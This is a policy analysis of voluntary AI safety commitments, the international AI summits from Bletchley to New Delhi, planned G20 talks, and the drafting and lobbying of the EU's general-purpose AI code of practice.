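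The agreement was opt-in, so the White House could have announced it with five or six companies. It added eight more in 53 days by offering them nearly the same text. If all of the eventual signatories had needed to agree before any could begin, the commitments would have started a year later, when Apple joined. Starting with four companies probably made the drafting easier, but that can't explain why the others joined so readily.

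The commitments' low demands explain more of the companies' behaviour. The companies agreed to a text with no deadlines, penalties or measure of success, and most of them could comply at first by carrying on as before. The White House could not give Axios a timeline for checking progress. Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, then added that it needed legislation.

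The October order was longer and much more demanding than the July commitments, yet the administration issued it about three months after announcing them. Officials had already begun work on the order by July, the same president was pushing them, and they did not need the companies' consent. Presidential pressure could apparently produce a demanding text quickly when the government acted alone, while the July text, which needed voluntary signatures, was weak.

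### How much the companies delivered

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories for *MIT Technology Review* what they had done to meet the commitments, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that the companies had made progress on testing, watermarking and safety research. She found less evidence that they were sharing information, rewarding outsiders for reporting problems or publishing results.

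Wang and colleagues then scored all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately judged each company on each indicator, making 480 judgements each, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. A company's score is the percentage of indicators it met.

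The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, those companies may have signed quickly because the commitments required little of them. But the early group also contained most of the large frontier developers, which have more staff to write safety documents.

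Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (Wang and colleagues also print a figure of 22.9%, but it doesn't fit the company scores they report.) Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outside reports, where eight companies scored zero.

All sixteen companies received credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

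The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and automatically received full scores. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Excluding the automatic scores would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

A more serious objection is that Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence. Except in the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose its work, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they secure model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

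The true figure could still be below 53%, because the scoring was generous in places. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The total also depends on how the text was divided into indicators. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only two cover paying outsiders who report flaws, so a company gains more by publishing long reports than by offering those payments.

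The scores also can't show what the commitments changed, because there is no matching score for early 2023. For instance, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they already had a commercial reason to do that. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future agreements publish a report within, say, six months, listing what they did for each promise. If the seven companies had published such reports in January 2024, it would be easier to tell which of their practices were new.

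### After the change of administration

Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The executive order was part of that next step, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. He did not undo the commitments, which had never come with a system for monitoring compliance, so there was little for a new administration to dismantle. But the officials who had promised to press the companies had left office.

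It is unclear whether the commitments still apply. The companies said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not specify whose regulations. An American company could argue that its promises stand because no federal law has met that condition, or that the European Union's rules for general-purpose models have already replaced them.

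Under a later voluntary scheme, which the Trump administration ordered on 2 June 2026, the government can review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that by late June some AI executives were complaining that the administration's case-by-case controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed. Six companies signed a separate accord that September.

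## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The seven companies that made promises at the White House in July 2023 were all American. By then Britain was already planning a meeting that would bring in other governments, including China's. That meeting, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the first of four AI summits. The others were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the last in February 2026.

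The summits are best understood as one forum, since each host took over from the last and many of the same governments and companies returned. But each host chose its own agenda, and the summit's name changed accordingly. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

The table also covers the principles that guests of King Charles III worked on in autumn 2026. Preparation time runs from a summit's public announcement to its opening or, for the King's principles, from the first meeting to publication. Page lengths are approximate.

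| Meeting | Preparation | Convener | Main text | Signatories | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 147 days | Rishi Sunak, Britain | Declaration, 3 pages | 28 countries and the EU | No major power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 202 days | Britain and South Korea | 8 company commitments, 2 pages | 16 companies, later 20 | China did not sign a separate ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | 467 days | Emmanuel Macron, with Narendra Modi as co-chair | Statement with 6 priorities, 2 pages | About 60 countries and international bodies | United States, Britain |
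| New Delhi, February 2026 | 370 days | Narendra Modi, India | Declaration with 7 themes, a few pages | 86 countries and 2 international bodies | No major power |
| Dumfries House, September to December 2026 | About 11 weeks | King Charles III | 10 principles | No published list | Unknown |

More preparation did not bring more agreement. France had three times as long as Britain and lost two of the forum's founding members.

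### Five months to Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, before his government had settled on a date or a venue. In August he appointed two personal representatives to negotiate for him. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired ARIA, a government research funding agency, knew the developers. Jonathan Black had been Britain's sherpa at the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit, and he knew how to draft a text that governments would sign. They and a team of officials in the technology department had less than three months to prepare for the summit.

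Their link to Sunak probably saved time, because they could speak for him without first getting several ministries to agree. Sunak also kept the subject narrow. The summit dealt with frontier AI, although critics thought governments should concentrate on present harms such as lost jobs and entrenched bias, according to the BBC's *King Charles*.

Sunak's most disputed decision was to invite China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied to such objections that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the declaration along with the United States.

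The governments published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of the summit, so they had finished negotiating it before most delegates met. They recognised that models matching or exceeding the most advanced of the day pose particular safety risks and could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They also agreed to identify risks of shared concern and to develop their own policies, which might differ from country to country.

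No government took on a duty it could easily fail to meet, and Fearon's theory predicts quick agreement in such a case. Still, the American and Chinese governments had signed the same description of the danger, which later negotiators could cite.

The more practical agreement came on the second day, in a smaller meeting without China. Ten governments and the EU agreed with leading developers that governments should help test powerful models before release. The agreement was not binding. Sunak told reporters that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually but that legislation takes time, according to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*.

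This agreement has had mixed results. Britain's AI safety institute, which Sunak set up around the summit, tested new models from several developers, some jointly with its American counterpart. But access depended on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* (The Business Times) cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

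The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team published an interim version for the Seoul summit and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report is one of the clearest examples of a summit commitment that was kept, perhaps because scientists could write it without asking any company to change its behaviour.

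### How sixteen companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul

South Korea agreed at Bletchley to co-host a smaller, partly online summit about six months later. On the summit's opening day, 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as Villegas (2024) reported in *Global tech companies agree on 'historic' AI safety commitments*. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

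A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out its risk thresholds and what it will do if a model comes close to them. For example, a developer might decide that it must strengthen security and set stricter limits on use before releasing a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

Anthropic had published the first prominent framework of this kind in September 2023. Before Bletchley, British ministers asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued a list of suggested practices, which included setting thresholds in advance. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit.

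The hosts were therefore asking thirteen companies to do what three had already done. This made the text easier to negotiate, since nobody could claim the task was impossible and the three best-known developers had almost nothing left to do. The task still required real work from most of the others.

In the most demanding promise, each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. Read on its own, this is much stronger than anything in the White House commitments of the previous year. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, so a developer could avoid ever having to stop by setting them high.

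One practical advantage of the commitments over those of 2023 was their deadline. In February 2025, anyone outside a company could check whether it had published a framework.

Governments negotiated separately from companies. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted one declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement in which they agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement, although Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the company commitments. If the hosts had required every government and company to approve a single text, they would probably have had to proceed without China or weaken the promises.

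### What the companies delivered

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The count includes xAI even though it published only a draft that day. It gave itself three more months to finish, missed that deadline too, and published a final version in August 2025. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the six that had published nothing.

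Four more companies had joined the commitments since May, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, also published frameworks. In March 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of the twenty signatories with published frameworks.

The deadline seems to have hurried the companies that were willing to comply. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the last eight days before the summit, which is hard to explain if they were working at their own pace. The other companies faced no penalty beyond a little bad publicity, which apparently wasn't enough to make them comply.

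Publishing a framework is also easier than writing a good one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify and analyse risks, what they do about them and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice from each of its rivals would have scored 52%.

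Some of those low scores reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear engineers know far more about how their machines fail than AI developers know about their models, so a developer may be unable to state a numerical limit on risk. But two of the gaps bear directly on the Seoul promises. The companies generally did not define in measurable terms how much risk they would tolerate, or specify which capabilities would make them pause development. Without those details, an outsider can't tell when a company ought to stop.

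Companies can also revise their frameworks on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change, but its promise now depends partly on what its least careful competitor does, which the Seoul text did not provide for.

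By 2026 the frameworks had a firmer legal basis than when the companies first promised them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and developers that sign the safety chapter of the European code take on a similar duty for their most advanced models. The Seoul commitments were not solely responsible, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, but legislators found it easier to require a kind of document that a dozen companies had already produced. The law does more to ensure that developers have a framework than that they keep their promise to stop, because each developer still writes most of what it must follow.

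### Paris and the two refusals

Macron wanted the summit to cover more than AI's dangers. The French organisers divided the work into AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mostly under trust. One of the final statement's six priorities lists "safe" among the qualities AI should have, alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". About 60 countries and international bodies signed it, including China and India.

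The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance, whose administration had been in office for three weeks, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry and that nobody would win the future through "hand-wringing about safety". The American government didn't publish detailed objections to the text, so his speech is the best guide to why it didn't sign.

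A British government spokesperson gave almost the opposite explanation, saying that Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Some observers suspected that Britain was trying to stay close to the new American administration. The government denied this, and it did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

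If both governments meant what they said, no small change of wording would have satisfied both. More detail on global governance might have won over Britain, but the Trump administration would have liked the statement even less. Underdal's law doesn't quite fit either refusal, because the statement was already weak enough for about 60 signatories to accept, and Britain complained that it was too weak.

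The long preparation may have hurt the negotiations. The French organisers had fifteen months to consult widely, but governments changed in that time. By February 2025, Sunak and President Joe Biden had left office, and South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, Sunak's co-host at the Seoul summit. By the time the text was ready to sign, any understanding with the Biden administration was of little use to French negotiators.

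Because the statement was opt-in, the other governments could publish it anyway. But they did not set a new deadline for the six original Seoul signatories that still had no framework, or ask developers for a new commitment of similar importance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

### New Delhi and the wider agenda

As the Paris meeting closed, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered to host the next summit. His government organised the New Delhi summit around seven themes, including safe and trusted AI, skills, energy, science, economic growth and wider access to computing power. Poorer countries wanted money and computing power, which had barely been discussed at Bletchley.

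India got far more signatures than any earlier host. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, delayed the declaration for a day while more countries joined. When it came out on 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international bodies had endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China.

The United States signed the declaration a day after Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently did not think the declaration amounted to such governance. On safety, the signatories recognised the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. They also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools that countries and companies may use if they wish, but nothing in the declaration requires a developer to hold back a model.

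Companies made separate promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The participants included Indian developers such as Sarvam AI as well as foreign ones. They agreed to help governments make policy on jobs and skills by sharing anonymised data on how people use AI, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings.

The second promise has some value for safety. Safeguards that work in English can fail in languages with less training data, and a user can sometimes get a dangerous answer just by translating the question. But neither promise included a risk threshold or a condition for withholding a model, which had been the main subjects in Seoul.

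The wider agenda may not be what diluted the summits' safety content. The timing fits, since the governments went from a declaration almost entirely about frontier risk to one in which safety was one theme of seven. But Seoul's hosts had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and they still obtained the strongest company promises of the series by putting them in a separate text for companies, with its own deadline. India also had a separate text for companies but used it mainly for economic data and language coverage.

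The host's requests to the companies seem to have mattered more than the number of subjects the governments discussed. The change of American administration also mattered, because after January 2025 the United States would probably not have signed a declaration with firm safety duties, however narrow its agenda.

There is also a case for India's choice. Countries that don't build frontier models have little reason to attend a forum that discusses only the developers' safeguards, and they can't press for stronger safeguards if they stay away. But they may not press for them even if they attend. In New Delhi, most of what they obtained concerned access.

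### The King's principles

In a recorded message to the 2023 Bletchley summit, King Charles called on governments to confront the risks of AI with urgency and unity, according to Fox News' *Britain's King Charles III demands 'urgency' and 'unity' to address AI risk* (2023). He convened his own meeting at Dumfries House in September 2026. Beforehand, a royal official said the King would listen and encourage debate without offering his own views, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*.

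Confidential drafting talks followed, and the Ditchley Foundation published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. They start from the idea that AI is an engine of human progress and call for "prudence at the frontier". According to AP, they also require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans to remain in control. The foundation said its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system" (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026).

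Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes other outlets' articles, describes positions that go further than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. Under these positions, humans should make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty. They also treat biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human direction, and attacks on critical systems as red lines that require international agreement. Governments would still have to reach that agreement, which is the hard part.

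News reports differ on how far the companies committed themselves. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that the companies agreed on the principles, while Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the text as "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Freedom Bunker reports that none of them formally signed, and that royal sources treated their help with drafting and presence at the launch as voluntary support. The foundation's announcement is consistent with this, as it lists no signatories.

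A company that helps draft a text commits to less than one that signs it. If a developer later releases a model that humans struggle to control, its executives can say they only contributed to a discussion. The text also sets no reporting duty or deadline, so nobody could repeat the simple check that was possible after Seoul.

Several people at the launch acknowledged that much work remained. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers would have to put the principles into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The King wanted "rapid and practical implementation" and suggested that the principles might grow into a "Machina Carta", according to ABP Live's *Britain's King Charles celebrates new set of 'Humane Principles for AI'*. The name would match two sets of principles for sustainable business that he already promotes.

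### The plan for a G20 agreement

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants governments to go further. On 22 September 2026, the week after the King's meeting, he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. Britain then had 431 days until the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, slightly less time than France had before the Paris summit.

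He has since outlined four safeguards for what he calls a Manchester Compact. Humans should be able to monitor AI systems and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents. Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology. As a first step, Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is expected to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

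In the speech covered by ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026), Burnham explained that his model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles that each country then put into effect. With small groups, fewer people would have to agree on each draft. The comparison is weaker on motive, because governments today want their AI developers to keep growing. In 2008 every large economy was losing money and its leaders knew it, so the moment was close to ripe in Zartman's sense.

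Burnham may be hoping that cyberattacks will supply the missing pressure. He told members of parliament that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, so it is hard to know how serious the attacks were.

The greatest obstacle is the American government. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejects the kind of global rules Burnham wants. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes a plan that needs both American and Chinese approval and says few people know what form it would take. An anonymous senior figure familiar with the British discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing", which countries could choose to join.

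At Johannesburg in November 2025, the other G20 leaders adopted a declaration despite an American boycott and Argentina's withdrawal from the negotiations, as Mohan (2025) reports in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*. Modi proposed a global AI compact at the same summit, with human oversight and a ban on using AI for crime and terrorism. But an AI agreement without the United States would leave out the home government of most frontier developers, though those companies could still join voluntarily, as they did in Seoul.

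A text that resembled earlier ones would be easier for every member to accept. In 2019, G20 governments adopted non-binding AI principles taken from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI in terms of competition or rivalry. He takes this as a sign of steady cooperation. But the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips in the last years of that period, so the governments may have left their disagreements out of the documents.

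Burnham's government is putting the international agreement ahead of an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That choice gives him more to lose if the talks fail. Parliament could pass binding rules without American or Chinese consent. If ministers wait for the Manchester talks and these produce another set of broad principles, Britain will have spent more than a year without binding rules.

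## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike Burnham's government, the European Union began with a law. The AI Act imposes broad duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and thirteen independent experts spent most of a year writing a code of practice explaining how companies could meet them. The experts published three drafts, with notes on many of their changes, so outsiders can follow this negotiation more closely than most.

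### Why the law needed a code

Article 53 of the Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document them, give information to firms that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their makers must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect them from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

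Those duties leave unclear which risks a company must test for and whether its own staff can do the testing. In EU law, technical standards often settle such details, but the standards bodies had not yet written any for these models. Article 56 therefore required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate a code, according to the *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

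A company that rejects the code still has all the same legal duties, so refusing to sign it was less comfortable than refusing to join the White House commitments of 2023.

Nearly 1,000 participants helped write the code, but its safety part applies to very few companies. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number at 5 to 15.

### How the experts wrote it

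The AI Office set a deadline of 25 August 2024 for its call for participants and expected to have the code ready by April 2025, according to the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A parallel public consultation drew 427 submissions.

In September the AI Office appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office chose people with no financial interest in the outcome.

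The participants divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally. Model makers also met the chairs in separate workshops, starting on 23 October. National officials followed the work through the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states.

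Each round worked in much the same way. The chairs published a draft, the working groups met online, participants sent written comments, and the chairs revised the text.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the opening session to the first draft | 30 September to 14 November 2024 | 45 |
| Written comments on the first draft | 14 to 28 November | 14 |
| Revision | 28 November to 19 December | 21 |
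| Written comments on the second draft | 19 December to 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Revision | 15 January to 11 March | 55 |
| Written comments on the third draft | 11 to 30 March | 19 |
| Revision and publication | 30 March to 10 July | 102 |

Participants had a total of 60 days to send comments, about a fifth of the 283 days. Reading the comments also adds to the time consultation takes. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They published the second draft 21 days after the comments closed, so they would have had to read about 17 submissions a day without a day off.

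The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that a passage might be unchanged only because the drafters hadn't got to it yet. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March, and the final code was 69 days late.

### Who could decide what

Participants could comment but not vote, and the chairs did not need anyone's consent to the wording. The AI Office organised the talks and gave legal advice. By the start of August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board had confirmed that the finished code was adequate. Each company then chose whether to sign.

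This arrangement let the participants finish the code despite their number. They could not have done so if each had held a veto. It also left the companies with more power than the formal rules suggest, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers ignore it. A civil society representative said the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying.

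No single company could block the code, but a joint refusal by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would have ruined it. The Commission could have written common rules itself, which reduced that threat but did not remove it, because writing them would have taken more time.

The division of responsibilities between the chairs and the AI Office was less clear. In the second draft, the office noted that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that don't sign the code. The chairs were therefore consulting hundreds of people about a list that the office might take over.

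### Outside testing before release

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would commit signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The chairs had not decided when such testing was appropriate or who counted as a suitable tester, so they used the draft to ask participants.

Some participants wanted stricter rules, while others wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Model makers argued that the market for outside evaluators was still immature and that a commitment to outside testing could turn into a system of official approval before release. Everyone wanted the code's chairs to specify who was qualified to do the testing.

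Five weeks after the first draft, the chairs published a narrower duty with better definitions. A company would need outside assessors for each risk unless it had the expertise to judge that risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. Assessors had to know the field, be independent of the company, and keep its information secure. If the company searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could use its own staff and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' advice if it recorded the disagreement in its report.

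Suppose a developer trains a model that is much better at finding software flaws than anything available in Europe, but no better at biology than rival models. Under the second draft, the developer would need outside testing for cyberattack risks but could test for biological weapons risks itself.

The third draft reversed some of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards were much weaker overall than in the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final code requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

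Those exemptions are close to the December 2024 conditions. Most of the benefit of consultation on this subject seems to have come in the 35-day first round, and the provision changed less over the next 203 days.

The chairs met less resistance on testing after release. Few participants objected when the first draft said only that companies should enable "meaningful independent testing" of released models, partly because the wording was too vague to give companies much to object to. In the second draft, the chairs added possible measures of success, such as giving outside assessors access within 30 days of a request. At least one industry respondent then complained that the new text went far beyond normal practice.

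### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The chairs asked participants what to add to the list and whether AI-generated images of child sexual abuse belonged on it.

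In the second draft, the drafters made automated research part of the loss-of-control risk, leaving five risks. They also created a weaker category, "additional risks for consideration", which companies only had to consider when looking for further risks. This category included privacy violations, infrastructure failures and images of child abuse. Critics objected that this made it optional to address some serious harms.

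Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the weaker category, according to lobbying papers seen by Corporate Europe Observatory. The chairs moved it in the third draft. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about the treatment of such risks, but the final list has only four compulsory entries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide that discrimination isn't one.

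The campaigners regard the change as a lobbying victory. The order of events supports them, but the chairs also had a legal reason to make it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. A weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one, but it is not much help to someone designing a weapon. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, and the chairs had twice kept discrimination on the list under the same Act, so the law alone can't explain why they changed their minds in March.

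The second draft was stricter than the first on safety frameworks, which companies would review every six months instead of once a year. But the chairs removed the proposed performance indicators, including the 30-day limit on access, as they explained in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This made the code shorter and more flexible, but left outsiders with fewer numbers they could use to check compliance.

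### Why the code was late

The chairs blamed a lack of time. They wrote in the first draft that they had been unable to give detailed proposals enough thought, and in the next two that they needed longer to consult and deliberate. They first said this in November 2024, before most of the public fight over the code, so it is hard to dismiss as an excuse. The AI Act had allowed nine months for the work before anyone knew how long or difficult the text would be.

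Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers. The number of participants made more work for the chairs, but it doesn't explain the longest stretch of drafting, the 102 days after written comments on the third draft closed. By then, according to a participant from the human rights group Article 19, officials were telling civil society that only minor changes were possible.

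Company lobbying fits that period better. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The Commission planned workshops for 2 and 3 July to persuade developers to sign, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and more than 40 other academics and organisations had written to warn against giving in to industry.

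Much of this fight was about copyright. Business Europe, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter. A non-profit representative working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but that their resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Between the second and third drafts, a duty to check whether other people's datasets were lawful became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. CAIDP reported that participants still hadn't seen the final copyright provisions when the July workshops began.

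If copyright caused the delay, a dispute about books and films held up the safety rules. The Commission eventually published the code as three chapters, and it might have finished the safety chapter sooner by releasing each one when it was ready. But if the experts were trading concessions in one chapter for acceptance of another, separate releases would have made those trades harder.

The American government also applied pressure. In April 2025, shortly before the May deadline, its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. President Donald Trump had already threatened tariffs over European penalties on American technology companies. This pressure may have made the Commission more cautious in the last weeks, but it can't explain why the third draft was three weeks late in March. The Commission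 also kept the August date for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, despite the calls for delay described in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Most likely, an unrealistic timetable caused the early delays and bargaining for company signatures caused much of the rest. The chairs published no draft between 11 March and 10 July, so it is hard to be more exact.

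The August date seems to have mattered more than the May deadline, as one would expect from the research on trade talks. Without a code by August, companies would have had legal duties but no guidance on how to meet them.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, based their investigation on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. They accepted that the process was large, as the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, but complained that a few of them had a much better chance of persuading the chairs.

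Model makers could speak to the chairs in separate workshops. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the model makers on the reported invitation list. Most other participants attended crowded online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions beforehand and voted for their favorites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Some had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion.

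Short deadlines were also harder on small organisations. Many had one or two people following the whole process, while the largest companies had policy departments. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them, even though their presence might make the process look more balanced than it was.

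The campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman about the three consulting firms that helped the AI Office, all of which had ties to model makers (Euronews, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, replied that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though he thought they could be politically troubling. Insiders described the firms' work as mostly organisational, but it included summarising participants' written comments for the chairs.

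The main complaint received reasonable replies. The Commission explained on its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page that it held the workshops because the code was mainly for model makers. Their engineers know what a test costs and may be unwilling to discuss security in front of 1,000 people. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society at all.

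Those replies justify holding separate workshops for companies better than they justify not holding equivalent ones for everyone else. The chairs planned workshops for civil society only when they published the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission had also promised to share minutes of the company workshops with all participants, but the campaigners' sources said it had not.

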